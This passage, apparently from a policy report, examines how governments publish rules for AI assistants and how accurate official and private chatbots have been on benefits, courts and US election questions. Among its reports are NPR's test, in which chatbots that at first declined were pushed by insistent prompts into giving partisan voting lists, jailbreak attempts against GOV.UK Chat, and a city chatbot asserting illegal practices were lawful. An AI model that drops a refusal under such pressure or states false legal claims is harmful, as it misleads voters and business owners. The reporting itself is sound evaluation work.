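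Merluzzi's more modest proposal is to add ordinary web pages at stable addresses alongside the PDFs and calculators. Each page would show when it was last updated and what changed. This needs little new technology, but it requires regular work from both the staff who control the rules and those who run the website. Marin County in California has begun to assess how often AI tools cite its pages rather than secondary sites. Repeating the count after a redesign would show whether the format makes a difference.

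So far there is little direct evidence for this case. Business NH Magazine's *AI Blind Spots in NH Politics* describes a test in which AI tools answering questions about New Hampshire politics never linked to the state legislature's website. It suggests that the site's old technology and heavy use of PDFs might be the reason, which is plausible but only a guess. Democracy Works' *AI and Our Elections Trust Problem* (2026) warns that disinformation can fill the "data void" where election offices post nothing machines can read. Democracy Works is an American nonprofit that supplies election data to technology companies, so it has an interest in seeing more machine-readable data published.

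Some governments have changed their advice to web editors. The State of Georgia's digital office (2026) describes a move from search engine optimisation to "generative engine optimization", because people increasingly ask applications like ChatGPT about complex official processes.

### Election officials and voters who ask AI

Election officials mostly tell voters to come to them instead of asking AI. In ABC News' *Should you ask AI about voting?* (July 2026), Minnesota's secretary of state, Steve Simon, called the people who administer elections the most trusted source. New Hampshire's secretary of state, David Scanlan, is still giving voters the same message after a 2024 robocall used AI to imitate President Biden's voice. Scanlan also thinks AI might one day help officials get information to voters quickly.

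Kris Warner, West Virginia's secretary of state, pointed out that a voter in Harrison County might ask a chatbot about the county without naming the state, and seven other states have a Harrison County. Publishing official facts through a data service can help, because the service can require a state before it returns any rules. Democracy Works' *Integrating Election Data into Generative AI Tools* advises developers to respond to almost any election question by first asking users for at least their state.

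In August 2024, five secretaries of state responded to a chatbot that was giving wrong election rules in several states, according to Route Fifty's *To build trust in elections, focus on the ground level* (2024). Arizona's secretary of state has his own chatbot, BallotBot, which he updated before the 2026 midterms. StateScoop reported that users can only choose from prepared options, not type a question. This prevents the chatbot from misunderstanding questions, but a voter whose problem isn't on the list gets no help.

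States United advises officials to improve the websites that assistants read by adding structured labels to the page code, using plain language and keeping web addresses consistent. It also suggests seeking more news coverage of election rules, because news outlets supplied 15% of the links in its study, though it did not test whether this works. Its main request to AI companies is to link to the state's election website in every answer, whatever the format. It would also like them to rank official pages above Wikipedia, connect to live records of who has filed as a candidate, and show a banner that links to a nonpartisan voter service. The banner would stay correct even if the model made a mistake, because it is separate from the generated text.

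### Agreements between companies and election bodies

Several companies have accepted part of this advice. In 2024, when people asked ChatGPT where or how to vote, OpenAI directed them to CanIVote.org under an agreement with the National Association of Secretaries of State (OpenAI, 2024). By 2026 companies were also including election data in their assistants' answers, much of it from Democracy Works.

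The United States has about 10,000 election jurisdictions, which publish their rules in different ways. Researchers at the nonprofit Democracy Works collect these rules, check them with election offices and turn them into one structured feed. The nonprofit's *Powering the Election Information Infrastructure AI Depends On* (2026) explains that some platforms answer directly from the feed, some refer voters to a site such as Democracy Works' own TurboVote, and others do both. Election offices therefore don't need a separate connection to every technology company.

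Democracy Works (2026) announced its agreement with OpenAI in May. The data cover elections from federal to school board level in jurisdictions of more than 5,000 people. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) confirmed on 20 October, two weeks before the midterms, that the data feed was live in ChatGPT, with links to official sources. Richardson's *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (2026) announced that Google was adding polling places and registration deadlines to its AI search features and the Gemini app, using data from Democracy Works and from state and local governments. Anthropic instead refers users to TurboVote, through a banner that appears when they ask Claude about registration or polling places (*An update on our election safeguards*, 2026).

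All three companies therefore rely on the same nonprofit for at least part of their election information. Sharing a feed makes corrections fast, but an error in it could reach the users of several assistants at once. Developers also have to request a price for the feed, which a small charity might not be able to afford, whereas any assistant could use a free public feed.

Other companies had done less. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) found in June that Elon Musk's xAI had no clear elections policies, that Perplexity's 2024 election hub was inactive, and that Meta had published nothing about safeguards for its Meta AI assistant.

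### South Korea's official services in private apps

South Korea goes further and lets people complete official tasks through private companies' apps. Its interior ministry has sent notices, such as reminders to renew a driving licence, through the Naver and Kakao apps since 2021, according to Buaeri's *Naver and Kakao Launch Ministry of the Interior and Safety's 'National Secretary'*. In March 2026 the ministry began piloting an AI assistant in both apps. A user can type "Issue my certificate", prove their identity once and receive the document. The assistant can issue about 100 types of certificate and book more than 1,200 public facilities, such as sports centres and meeting rooms.

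Asia Economy's *Ministry of the Interior and Safety Launches Pilot Service* (2026) reports that both companies adapted their own language models for the pilot. Kakao also supplies the guardrail that filters harmful content (Kakao, 2026). The pilot is a hybrid of an official and a private assistant. It carries the ministry's branding and the ministry controls the documents, but it runs on a company's model inside a company's app, and the companies shape the conversation.

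A larger scheme, called AI for All, is due to start on 15 December. According to Nam's *Korea to provide free AI agents for all citizens through messenger, texts* (2026), three groups of companies, led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao, will offer free assistants through messaging apps, phone calls and texts. The service will include a chatbot for tax and other government business, according to AsiaOne's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says* (2026). The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under govt.-led project to launch Dec. 15* (2026) reports that the service uses domestic models. In July, Edaily reported that the government wanted two or three competing platforms to prevent a monopoly.

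The Korean approach shows that a government can connect private assistants to its own services without making people install another app. The March pilot can also combine a facility recommendation with information about local restaurants, which may be convenient but gives a company a chance to make money during an official task.

### Public scores for private assistants

A government that leaves the answers to companies can still test those answers, or pay someone else to test them, and publish the scores. CitizenQuery-UK, a benchmark from the Open Data Institute, tests models against GOV.UK guidance using a fixed set of questions and a standard way of scoring the answers. The institute has released the questions and the code, so a ministry, journalist or company can repeat the test when a new model appears. It plans to update the questions regularly and add Welsh.

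Structured records would make such tests easier to maintain. The heating grant's record already contains the right answer to "What is the income limit for a couple?", and when the department changes the limit, the answer key can change with it.

Benchmark scores can still be misleading. Public questions may end up in a model's training data, which lets the model score well from memory, so testers should keep some questions secret. They should test the finished assistant as well as the model behind it, because search tools and system prompts change the answers. A benchmark that takes its correct answers from GOV.UK also can't detect errors on that site.

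A government with its own assistant would be scoring its competitors, which is a good reason to fund an independent body to score assistants instead. The scores would also be useful to public buyers. The Open Data Institute argues that governments should avoid long contracts because models keep overtaking one another on price and performance.

### What companies could still ignore

Publishing a fact does not oblige a company to use it or show where it came from. In January 2024, OpenAI promised to direct voters to CanIVote.org, but Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reported that no GPT-4 response in its early tests mentioned the site. The promise concerned ChatGPT, while the testers rated the underlying model, so the result does not prove that OpenAI broke its promise, but it shows that a promise about one product may not cover others built on the same model.

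Companies can also change how they present official sources without consulting anyone. In February 2026, partway through the States United study, Google began replacing its written answers to election questions with bare lists of links. The average number of links rose from 3.7 to 9.6, but the text that had sometimes recommended the state's election website disappeared. When the researchers asked Google's AI why, it mentioned accuracy and making AI search easier to monetise, though a chatbot's account of its maker's motives is weak evidence.

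A government could require companies that use its live feed to show the date and the official link. It can't easily enforce this requirement on an open web page, and if the terms are too strict, a company may use whatever it finds elsewhere. Democracy Works cites research showing that people rarely click on sources after reading an AI summary, so the answer itself has to be right even when it includes a link. In its guidance, Democracy Works tells developers not to let AI tools paraphrase its data and not to store the data for long. An assistant that followed this guidance would display a registration deadline exactly as supplied and write only the text around it.

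### Who pays and who benefits

Another objection is that taxpayers would pay to maintain the records while companies earned money from the answers. This objection is weaker if the records are open to everyone, because a department has to keep its rules up to date anyway, and helpline staff, charities and an official assistant could use the same data. For example, Stanford University's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes VoteMate, a nonprofit assistant that answers questions about a voter's own ballot with data from Democracy Works and other sources. The objection is stronger when a government builds a special connection for a few companies. Charging them would recover some of the cost, but a flat fee would be hardest on small developers.

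### A slanted source

A government that has no control over an assistant's system prompt can still slant the facts it publishes. It can delete a page, leave an exception out of a record or describe a benefit cut as a reform. If every assistant relied on these facts, the slant would spread to all of them, and readers might not recognise the government's wording because it would appear under a company's name.

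Journalists can inspect published records and compare this month's version with last month's, which they can't do with a private system prompt. Dates and income limits are harder to slant than descriptions of a policy, so a government that wants to be trusted has reason to keep its records narrow and factual. In American elections, thousands of separate offices set and publish the details, so no single official can rewrite them all. A single national feed would weaken that safeguard if companies stopped checking it against the local offices' pages.

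## How accurate government assistants have been

Government assistants have a mixed record of reporting official pages correctly. New York City's MyCity chatbot told business owners they could do things the law forbids. GOV.UK Chat's operator reports that it is fully accurate about nine times in ten, and reviewers of a Canadian trial called AI Answers found errors in about one answer in twenty. Most of these scores come from the bodies that run the assistants. Each body defines "accurate" in its own way, so the scores shouldn't be used to rank the assistants.

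### New York's MyCity chatbot

Mayor Eric Adams announced the chatbot in October 2023 as part of an overhaul of the city's digital services, also called MyCity. The city's comptroller, who audits its agencies, dates the launch to September. The chatbot ran on Microsoft's AI service and was supposed to give business owners reliable information from more than 2,000 city web pages.

In March 2024, reporters from two non-profit newsrooms, The Markup and THE CITY, asked New York City's chatbot questions that a small business owner might ask. It told them that employers could take workers' tips, that businesses could refuse cash, and that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, a form of government rent support. All three are illegal in New York, apart from rare exceptions for vouchers. The chatbot also failed to give the correct minimum wage.

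These were false statements about settled law, not omissions. The person asking also had little reason to doubt them, because an owner who keeps the tips gains from the mistake while the staff lose money. But reporters look for questions likely to produce bad answers, so their test can't show how often the bot was wrong.

Adams kept the chatbot online and promised to fix it. The city labelled it a beta product and told users not to treat its answers as legal or professional advice. According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence*, reporters then asked the bot whether they could use it for professional business advice, and it said yes. The city later corrected some answers and seems to have narrowed the range of questions the bot would answer. In March 2025, the city added content on general city services.

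The New York City Comptroller's auditors also tested the chatbot and reported the results in their *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's MyCity System* (2025). When they asked about trash disposal for businesses, the bot replied that it had no information, but it gave a detailed answer when they asked again. It could not help with "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old", but it answered in detail once they moved "kid" to the end. Typing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the result. The auditors warned that these inconsistencies may be hardest on people with learning disabilities and those who speak English as a second language.

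By then the bot was also failing to answer many ordinary questions. The city's own analysis found that the bot had left unanswered 23 of 48 questions it should have answered, including who the mayor was and how to apply for childcare. The tighter limits after 2024 may have contributed, though the auditors did not establish a cause.

The city replied that the bot was more than 95% accurate from week to week. The auditors objected that the city had calculated this rate using the number of prompts its system recorded, rather than the number of questions people asked. Using the number of questions, accuracy in August 2025 ranged from 84.8% to 92.7%. The auditors also objected that the city's rate did not include answers that city staff had marked as having "Room for Improvement".

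The two sides interpreted the users' ratings just as differently. People asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025 and rated 70 of the answers, 50 of them negatively. The auditors reported that 71% of raters were dissatisfied. The city divided the negative ratings by all the answers and put negative feedback at about 2%. Neither figure is very useful for measuring accuracy, because the city treated unrated answers as satisfactory and the auditors relied on the roughly 3% of answers that were rated.

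Zohran Mamdani, who became mayor in January 2026, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" that month and named it as a possible saving when discussing a $12 billion budget gap. He put its cost at around half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) gives a reported cost of nearly $600,000 for building its foundations alone, and its running cost is unclear. The chatbot was a small part of the MyCity programme, which had cost more than $100 million in total. The city had taken the chatbot down by 4 February.

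### GOV.UK Chat from prototype to launch

Britain's Government Digital Service also found false answers in its first attempt at an assistant, a prototype it built in 2023 on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to answer questions using GOV.UK pages. Staff tested it in three internal phases, including red teaming, where colleagues from across government tried to provoke bad responses. A dozen users then tried it, followed by 1,000 invited users. *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (Government Digital Service, 2024) reports that the answers were not accurate enough for a site like GOV.UK. In a few cases the prototype presented false information as fact, mostly when the question was ambiguous or inappropriate. Some users dismissed the risk of error because they trusted the GOV.UK name.

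The Government Digital Service kept working on GOV.UK Chat and ran two larger pilots. The first, a web pilot announced in the agency's *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024), had 10,136 users, who asked 23,838 questions. In the second, 641 people used a test version of the GOV.UK app for four weeks in autumn 2025 and asked 2,670 questions. Reviewers scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs from the web pilot and the answers to 1,338 questions from the app. Over the whole period, accuracy rose from 76% on the earliest benchmark to 90%.

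Both people and software score the assistant's replies. For the automated scoring, staff pair each test question with an ideal answer, and a language model judges the reply. Its measures include factual precision, which usually means the share of the reply's claims that are correct, and factual recall, the share of the ideal answer's facts that the reply contains. If the ideal answer about childcare support has five facts, and the assistant gives four of them and adds nothing false, its precision is 100% and its recall is 80%. The agency's testing software, *govuk-chat-evaluation*, can use Amazon's Nova models as judges, which avoids having Claude grade its own answers. However, any AI judge can miss an error that an expert would catch.

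For the published accuracy figure, assessors rate an answer accurate only if it meets all the standards of published GOV.UK content, so an incomplete answer can fail even if every sentence in it is true. The Government Digital Service reports that the 10% of answers rated inaccurate often failed for this reason. Such failures are less alarming than New York's, but they can still cost people money.

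GOV.UK Chat also leaves some questions unanswered. It answers 88% of in-scope questions, meaning those that fall within the published guidance. Suppose people ask 15,000 in-scope questions, and the 90% accuracy figure applies to those that get an answer:

| Result | Calculation | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | 12% of 15,000 | 1,800 |
| An answer that is not fully accurate | 10% of 13,200 | 1,320 |
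| A fully accurate answer | 90% of 13,200 | 11,880 |

About 79% of the questions get a fully accurate answer, well below the headline figure. The 1,320 flawed answers matter more than the 1,800 missing ones, because people who get no answer know to look elsewhere. The agency's figures don't separate false answers from incomplete ones, but if half of the flawed answers were merely incomplete, 660 would contain something false. The table is not an estimate of GOV.UK Chat's actual errors, because some of the roughly 15,000 questions it handled in the seven weeks before its official launch were probably out of scope.

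Users barely seem to have noticed the improvement. In 2023, nearly 70% of the 157 people who answered a survey found the prototype useful, and just under 65% were satisfied. For the app version, 73% found it useful and 64% were satisfied, apparently from only 45 responses. Samples this small could easily hide a real change, and accuracy is hard for users to judge. They do notice speed, because satisfaction rose when the team simulated faster answers.

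During the pilots, users made 508 attempts to jailbreak the assistant, and the agency says its guardrails stopped all of them. That count can include only the attempts that staff or software recognised. The AI Security Institute also tested the system and found it resilient, but warned that nobody could guarantee every attempt would fail. These results concern deliberate misuse and are weak evidence of how accurately the assistant answers honest questions. Since the quiet release on 26 March 2026, the Government Digital Service has reported the same level of performance as in the recent pilot, but has not given a new percentage.

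The agency also claims higher scores than consumer assistants on questions about government. But the most obvious alternative to GOV.UK Chat is the site's own search box, and the assistant has only a modest advantage over it. The Government Digital Service reports that the assistant was faster and easier than browsing the site, but comparable to using its search. Users did find the assistant a better starting point for exploring a topic, because it can combine several pages in one answer.

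### Canada's AI Answers

Canada's federal government began testing AI Answers in the summer of 2025 by inviting people to try it on the page where they sign in to their online accounts. Visitors asked 1,763 questions over 19 days. The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with separate instructions for ten departments. AI Answers searches government websites and downloads the relevant pages when a question comes in, whereas GOV.UK Chat uses an index prepared in advance.

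Canadian Digital Service's *AI Answers* (2025) reports 95% accuracy in English and 94% in French, from an expert review of 800 questions. It calls this consistency rare because French "typically shows 20% higher error rates" in AI applications. In relative terms, the trial's French error rate of 6% was also 20% higher than its English rate of 5%, although a one-point gap could easily be chance in a sample of this size.

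The number of answers that experts checked is in doubt. The Canada.ca Experience Office, which has since published results from two further trials, repeats the figure of 800 but also says that experts evaluated 13% of questions in the first trial, which would be about 230. Its overall figure, 30% of questions across all three trials, fits 230 much better than 800. The accuracy rate might be the same either way, but it would be less certain if experts checked only 230 answers.

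| | Trial 1, June–July 2025 | Trial 2, October–November 2025 | Trial 3, December 2025–January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 1,763 | 2,866 | 3,222 |
| Questions evaluated | 800, or about 230 | 994 | 1,155 |
| Accurate answers | 94% | 95% | 96.7% |
| "Golden" answers | 66% | 80.5% | No figure |
| Positive user feedback | 88% | 77% | 65% |

A "golden" answer is fully correct and useful. In the first trial, 94% of answers were rated accurate but only 66% golden, so more than a quarter fell short without containing an outright error. In the third trial, reviewers complained most often that a link led to a general topic page instead of the page the user needed. The British assessors might have failed some of these answers as incomplete, and their standard may fall between Canada's "accurate" and "golden". Canada's 95% is therefore not evidence that AI Answers is better than GOV.UK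 Chat, which scored 90%.

Users' ratings fell from trial to trial while accuracy rose. The office attributes the latest rating to harder topics, such as employment insurance and public service pensions. That is plausible, and it is another reason to check the answers themselves rather than rely on ratings.

The team also restricted the questions people could ask. After June it blocked very short queries, because 12% of questions had been only one or two words long. It also cut the maximum length from 400 characters to 260, because long questions had often been confusing or included attempts to manipulate the system. Both changes are sensible, but they keep some of the hardest questions out of the test. Someone with complicated circumstances may need more than 260 characters to describe them.

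Checking the answers revealed faults in the government's own pages. For example, the employment department found outdated instructions for submitting forms. A reviewer who only compared the answer with the page would not have noticed that the instructions were outdated.

### How well human staff do the same job

These scores mean little without knowing how often government staff answer such questions correctly. Canada has unusually good evidence because its Auditor General tested the tax agency's call centres. Between February and May 2025, her staff made 167 calls asking general questions about tax and benefits. They also reviewed recordings of 153 calls from the public, some of them about the caller's own account. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada published the results in *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025).

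| Subject | Test calls: accurate | Test calls: complete | Recorded calls, general questions: accurate | Recorded calls, account questions: accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual taxes | 17% | 17% | 50% | 93% |
| Benefits | 56% | 33% | 89% | 98% |
| Business taxes | 54% | 31% | 80% | 71% |

Staff accurately answered only 17% of the auditors' general questions about individual tax. They did far better when they could look at the caller's account, which neither GOV.UK Chat nor AI Answers can do. Official assistants are supposed to explain general rules, the area where staff did worst.

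The 17% and 95% scores come from different sets of questions, so the 78-point gap doesn't measure how much better AI Answers is than people. The auditors chose their own questions, while AI Answers was scored on whatever visitors asked, including many questions about signing in. Real callers got better answers to general questions than the auditors did, but only about a fifth of calls are general, so those percentages may come from about ten calls per subject. A fair comparison would put the same questions to both. Even so, the evidence is strong enough to reject the assumption that an assistant with a 10% error rate must be worse than the service people get now.

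Many callers never reach staff. The agency received more than 32 million calls in 2024–25, and agents answered about a third of them, after an average wait of 31 minutes. Callers who give up can use the assistant, look on a website, or guess.

The auditors also put six tax questions to Charlie, the agency's chatbot, and to other publicly available AI tools. Charlie got two right and the public tools got five. The comparison is limited because Charlie was a different kind of system. CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025) describes it as rule-based, so it did not generate new text as a language model does. The Auditor General, Karen Hogan, told a parliamentary committee that it held only general information about personal income tax, according to openparliament.ca. Only two of her six questions were about individual taxes, so Charlie may have had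 no information on the other four. Six questions is also a very small sample, since each one moves the score by 17 percentage points.

The Canada Revenue Agency has since given its chatbot, Charlie, a language model. In *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025), the agency promised that by early November Charlie would draw on more than 18,000 web pages, up from 6,000. The new version scored about 90% in the agency's own tests before release, according to iPhone in Canada's *Auditor General Slams Ottawa's $18 Million CRA Chatbot 'Charlie'* (2025), but nobody has confirmed that figure in public use.

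### Alaska's assistant for probate

Accuracy is especially important in courts, because filing the wrong form can harm a whole family's case. Alaska's court system built the Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA) to guide people through probate, the process that transfers a dead person's property. The project was supposed to take three months, but NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn't go smoothly* (2026) reported that after more than a year the team was still dealing with false answers.

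According to the Cyberjustice Laboratory's *AI as a Gateway to Justice*, the court's legal staff turned official documents into questions and answers so that AVA would not have to interpret raw web pages. AVA still invented information. For example, when asked where to get legal help, it suggested the alumni network of an Alaska law school, although Alaska has no law school.

The team wrote 91 test questions but cut the list to 16 because checking all the answers by hand took too long. The 16 included questions that AVA had previously got wrong, complicated questions and basic ones. This is a reasonable way to check whether known faults have come back, but a weak basis for an accuracy rate. Even if an assistant got 16 randomly chosen questions right, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 17%, compared with about 3% if it got all 91 right.

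Stacey Marz, the court system's administrative director, had wanted AVA to do what her human helpline staff do, but she gave up that aim because its answers were still sometimes inaccurate or incomplete. The court released a more limited AVA in January 2026, according to Court Leader (2026). In one configuration, processing 20 questions cost only 11 cents, but lawyers and court staff spent more than a year writing and checking, trying to make AVA reliable.

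Other legal chatbots have reportedly done better. Thomson Reuters describes one whose team reached 99% accuracy through repeated testing and refinement. Like the British and Canadian figures, this one depends on which questions the testers chose and what they counted as correct.

### What separated failure from success

MyCity and AVA both gave false answers, even though MyCity was built to answer from the city's own pages and AVA had material that lawyers had prepared for it. This can happen when a search misses the relevant passage or a language model adds something that no passage contains. Restricting the sources does help keep answers current. The Government Digital Service concluded that retrieval gives more accurate answers than fine-tuning (training a model further on GOV.UK's text) because the pages change so often.

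Newer models probably explain part of the improvement in accuracy since 2023. But the British team also reworked the search, instructions and guardrails over the same period, and the agency's figures don't show how much each change contributed.

Canada's trials hint that accuracy depends on more than the model. The Canada.ca Experience Office names only GPT-4.1 in its account of the trials, yet the share of golden answers rose from 66% to 80.5%. If the model did stay the same, the gain could have come from better search and translation, but also from easier questions or more generous reviewers. In Alaska, a consultant on the project said that the false answers persisted "regardless of the model".

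Recent technology doesn't guarantee accuracy. Malaysia relaunched its MyGOV chatbot in August 2026 with the ability to retrieve people's personal government records. SoyaCincau's *MyGOV AI chatbot is back but it gets some answers wrong* (2026) reports that it still got basic answers wrong when journalists tested it. This was one outlet's test, so it doesn't establish an error rate. Singapore was still testing its own chatbot that month, according to CNA's *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible* (2026), so that chatbot is too new to have a track record.

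The evidence is clearest on testing before launch. In 2023, Britain and New York City each had a chatbot that answered from official pages and sometimes made things up. Britain tested its version with about 1,000 invited people, decided it was not accurate enough and spent more than two years improving it before opening it to every user of its government app. New York opened its version to the public. When the comptroller's auditors later asked for evidence of testing, the city produced a one-page summary from 2023 that was too vague to show whether anyone had checked for inaccurate or inconsistent answers. Britain's caution meant that far fewer people received bad answers, though it did not make the prototype itself more accurate.

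Monitoring helps only if it leads to corrections. The Government Digital Service has software that flags possible problems in live conversations for staff to review. New York also monitored its chatbot, with weekly reports and two ways for users to leave feedback. Its August 2025 report recorded no inconsistent answers, but the auditors found some by asking the same question twice. No operator has compared accuracy with and without monitoring, so these deployments don't show how much less accurate the assistants would be without it.

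An operator could separate these causes fairly simply by running the same questions through the old and new models with the same search and instructions, then keeping the model fixed and changing the search. The British agency already has much of what it would need for this, because its testing software is designed to evaluate parts of the system individually.

### Who marks the answers

Almost every accuracy rate for these assistants comes from the operator or its partners. In Canada, the reviewers included staff from the departments whose pages supplied the answers. These staff know the rules best, but they also have an interest in a good result. An AI system scored 174 of the answers in the third trial. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a British minister telling Parliament in March 2026 that GOV.UK Chat undergoes "independent evaluation", but the 90% figure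 comes from the agency itself.

The Canadian call centre audit shows how much ratings can change when an outsider does the marking. The Auditor General's staff re-marked a sample of recorded calls that the tax agency's own evaluators had rated. For individual taxes, the agency had rated 87% of calls accurate and complete, while the auditors rated 84% accurate but only 74% complete. For business taxes, the agency had passed every call, but the auditors rated 90% accurate and only 50% complete. In one case, an evaluator had passed a call after assessing a single answer, when the others were wrong. The calls were answered by people rather than AI assistants, and the sample was only 51 evaluations, but the results suggest that operators checking their own service are more likely to overlook omissions than false statements.

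Outsiders can't repeat the British test, because the agency had not released its questions and ideal answers when it published its official record in October 2025. Keeping some questions and answers secret is sensible for any benchmark, but the agency could publish a portion, along with the assistant's answers and marks, so that others could check the marking.

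## How accurate private assistants are on the same questions

Private assistants make few outright errors on simple questions about voting, but they do much worse when a rule has changed recently or has exceptions. Three American studies from 2026 reported headline failure rates of 0%, 13.9% and 29%. The rates differ mostly because the researchers asked different questions and counted different things as failures. There is less evidence on benefits and tax. None of the three studies included an official assistant, so they don't show whether a government service would have done better.

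### Simple questions about voting

States United tested ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries twice. In September and October 2025, its researchers collected 497 answers from six states to three questions: how to register, when the primary was and when the general election was. They found a factual error in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's. In January and February 2026, they collected 402 answers from three of those states to a longer list of questions and found no errors.

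Some of this improvement is probably real, but the questions and states changed between rounds, so the two error rates aren't directly comparable. The zero error rate also includes 79 answers, out of 402, that were only lists of links. The researchers got those 79 using a Google account with a history of browsing sites that question election results. That leaves at most 323 answers with any text to check. Even if all 323 were independent, a true error rate of almost 1% could still have produced no errors.

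ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor, and in roughly a third of its answers about the races for attorney general and secretary of state. Arizona accounted for many of these omissions because it had at least nine candidates for governor and others could still enter the race.

ChatGPT mentioned the state's election website in 39.4% of its answers, and Google's written summaries did so in 55.6%. When the researchers asked for the nearest polling place, which depends on the voter's address, ChatGPT mentioned the site 88.2% of the time, compared with about a third of the time on other questions. It can evidently refer people to the official site, but often doesn't when it gives its own answer. States United treats these referrals as its most important measure of usefulness, which is a demanding standard because a voter who gets the right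 deadline may not need the link.

### Rules that have changed or have exceptions

*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) found far more failures with harder questions. The study comes from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism and online manipulation. In June 2026, the researchers asked six models 15 voting questions about each of ten states, in English and Spanish, with web search on. Seven questions were the same for every state, and eight covered that state's own rules or recent changes to them. The researchers chose the states partly because their election laws had changed or were in dispute, so the results don't describe the whole country.

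Before grading, the team wrote a full answer to each question from official sources, including deadlines and exceptions. An AI model flagged possible faults in the assistants' replies, and seven analysts then graded each reply. Of the 900 replies in English, 71% were accurate and complete, 16% incomplete or unclear, 6% outdated and 6% inaccurate.

The researchers estimate that 12% of the answers could seriously mislead a voter, excluding incomplete ones. But their marking guide defines an incomplete answer as one that could lead to a rejected ballot, a missed deadline or a voter being turned away. By that definition, the full 29% could cause someone trouble.

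The models differed widely in the share of answers that were accurate and complete:

| Model | Company | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 89% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Google | 84% | Below 64% |
| Grok 4.3 | xAI | 66% | About 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 64% | About 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 63% | 40% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 61% | 38% |

With 150 English answers per model, chance could explain the differences among the bottom four but not the lead of the top two. The top two models come from the two companies with the most users. The 71% average gives every model equal weight. Weighting each score by the number of Americans who told Ipsos in March that they had used that company's assistant in the past week raises the average to about 82%. This rough estimate leaves out DeepSeek and assumes that the companies' apps perform like the models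 in the test.

Several models made the same mistakes, so asking a second assistant would often have confirmed the error. In Arizona, officials contact voters whose signature on a mail ballot doesn't match their records. Every model except Gemini said that these voters had five business days after the election to fix the problem, but a temporary law had changed this to five calendar days, which moved the 2026 deadline from 10 November to 8 November. In Pennsylvania, all six models said in at least one language that a missing or wrong date on the envelope could invalidate a mail ballot, although a court had ruled in 2025 that this alone was not enough.

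The answers also depend on how a voter asks. Utah's mail ballots require four digits from an identity document, but officials will still count a ballot without them if the signature matches. When the researchers asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers explained the exception. When they asked three broader questions about voting by mail, as someone who had never heard of the rule would, only 4 of 36 answers did.

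These results suggest that accuracy doesn't depend on restricting an assistant to official pages, a feature that supporters of official assistants value. The two most accurate models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini, took 95% and 38% of their citations from government sites, respectively. Whether a model searched at all seems to matter more. Answers without citations, probably written without a web search, were complete only a third of the time, and less than a tenth of the time in Spanish.

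Across all six models, the share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71% in English to 55% in Spanish, mainly because the Spanish answers left out more. The share fell from 77% to 42% for answers on whether people could vote by mail. Canada's official assistant scored almost the same in English and French, perhaps because the federal government publishes its pages in both languages. The two tests differed too much in their questions and marking to show that government ownership caused the smaller gap.

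### Errors in the last weeks before the midterms

The American broadcaster NPR reported the third study the day before the November 2026 midterms, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had commissioned the Dewey Square Group to ask seven chatbots real voters' questions. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that 13.9% of the October answers on voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate. A smaller share, 5.9%, contained a mistake serious enough to mislead someone, who might then register too late or turn up to vote on the wrong day.

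Claude gave wrong or outdated information on one in three voting questions, Microsoft's Copilot on one in four, and ChatGPT on one in ten. The other four chatbots, Perplexity and three Google products, did so about 7% of the time on average, assuming all seven received equal numbers of questions. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones.

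Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active because IFPG had done part of its research through an API, which lets software send questions directly to a model. IFPG answered that it had compared Claude's API and web responses and found them similar, but the comparison was internal, so outsiders can't check it. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers to election questions.

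OpenAI's main objection concerned a different test in the same report. NPR's journalists posed as three New York voters and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first. After two or three prompts, which often included a claim that the user was in a hurry, all but Gemini gave lists of candidates to the liberal and conservative voters. OpenAI said that this deliberate attempt to draw out a particular response did not reflect how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic said requests for voting advice made up about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude in one week of September. These replies help show how rarely the problem arises, but they don't address the finding that 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated.

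The Washington Post ran a broader test in October, asking six chatbots to write guides to everything on a voter's ballot. Wilkins (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* that the newspaper examined 3,000 guides. One for Missouri included a Senate seat that was not up for election. When given an exact address, the chatbots failed to find the congressional district 48% of the time, and 22% of the districts they did name were wrong, so they got about four in ten right overall. Wilkins's article presents the 48% as an error rate, although giving no district is much less harmful than giving the wrong one. An official lookup tool can match an address to its district directly, so a chatbot has little reason to work out the district from web pages.

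Wilkins also cites a Pew Research Center survey from late October that found only 8% of American voters had used a chatbot to look up election information. Errors like those in these tests therefore affected far fewer people than the half of American adults who use chatbots.

### Why the figures differ

The three studies disagree less than their headlines suggest:

| Study | Questions and assistants | What counted as a failure | Rate |
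|---|---|---|---|
| States United, early 2026 | Basic questions in three states; ChatGPT and Google | A factual error | 0% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, June 2026 | Basic and difficult questions in ten states; six models | An inaccurate or outdated answer | 12% |
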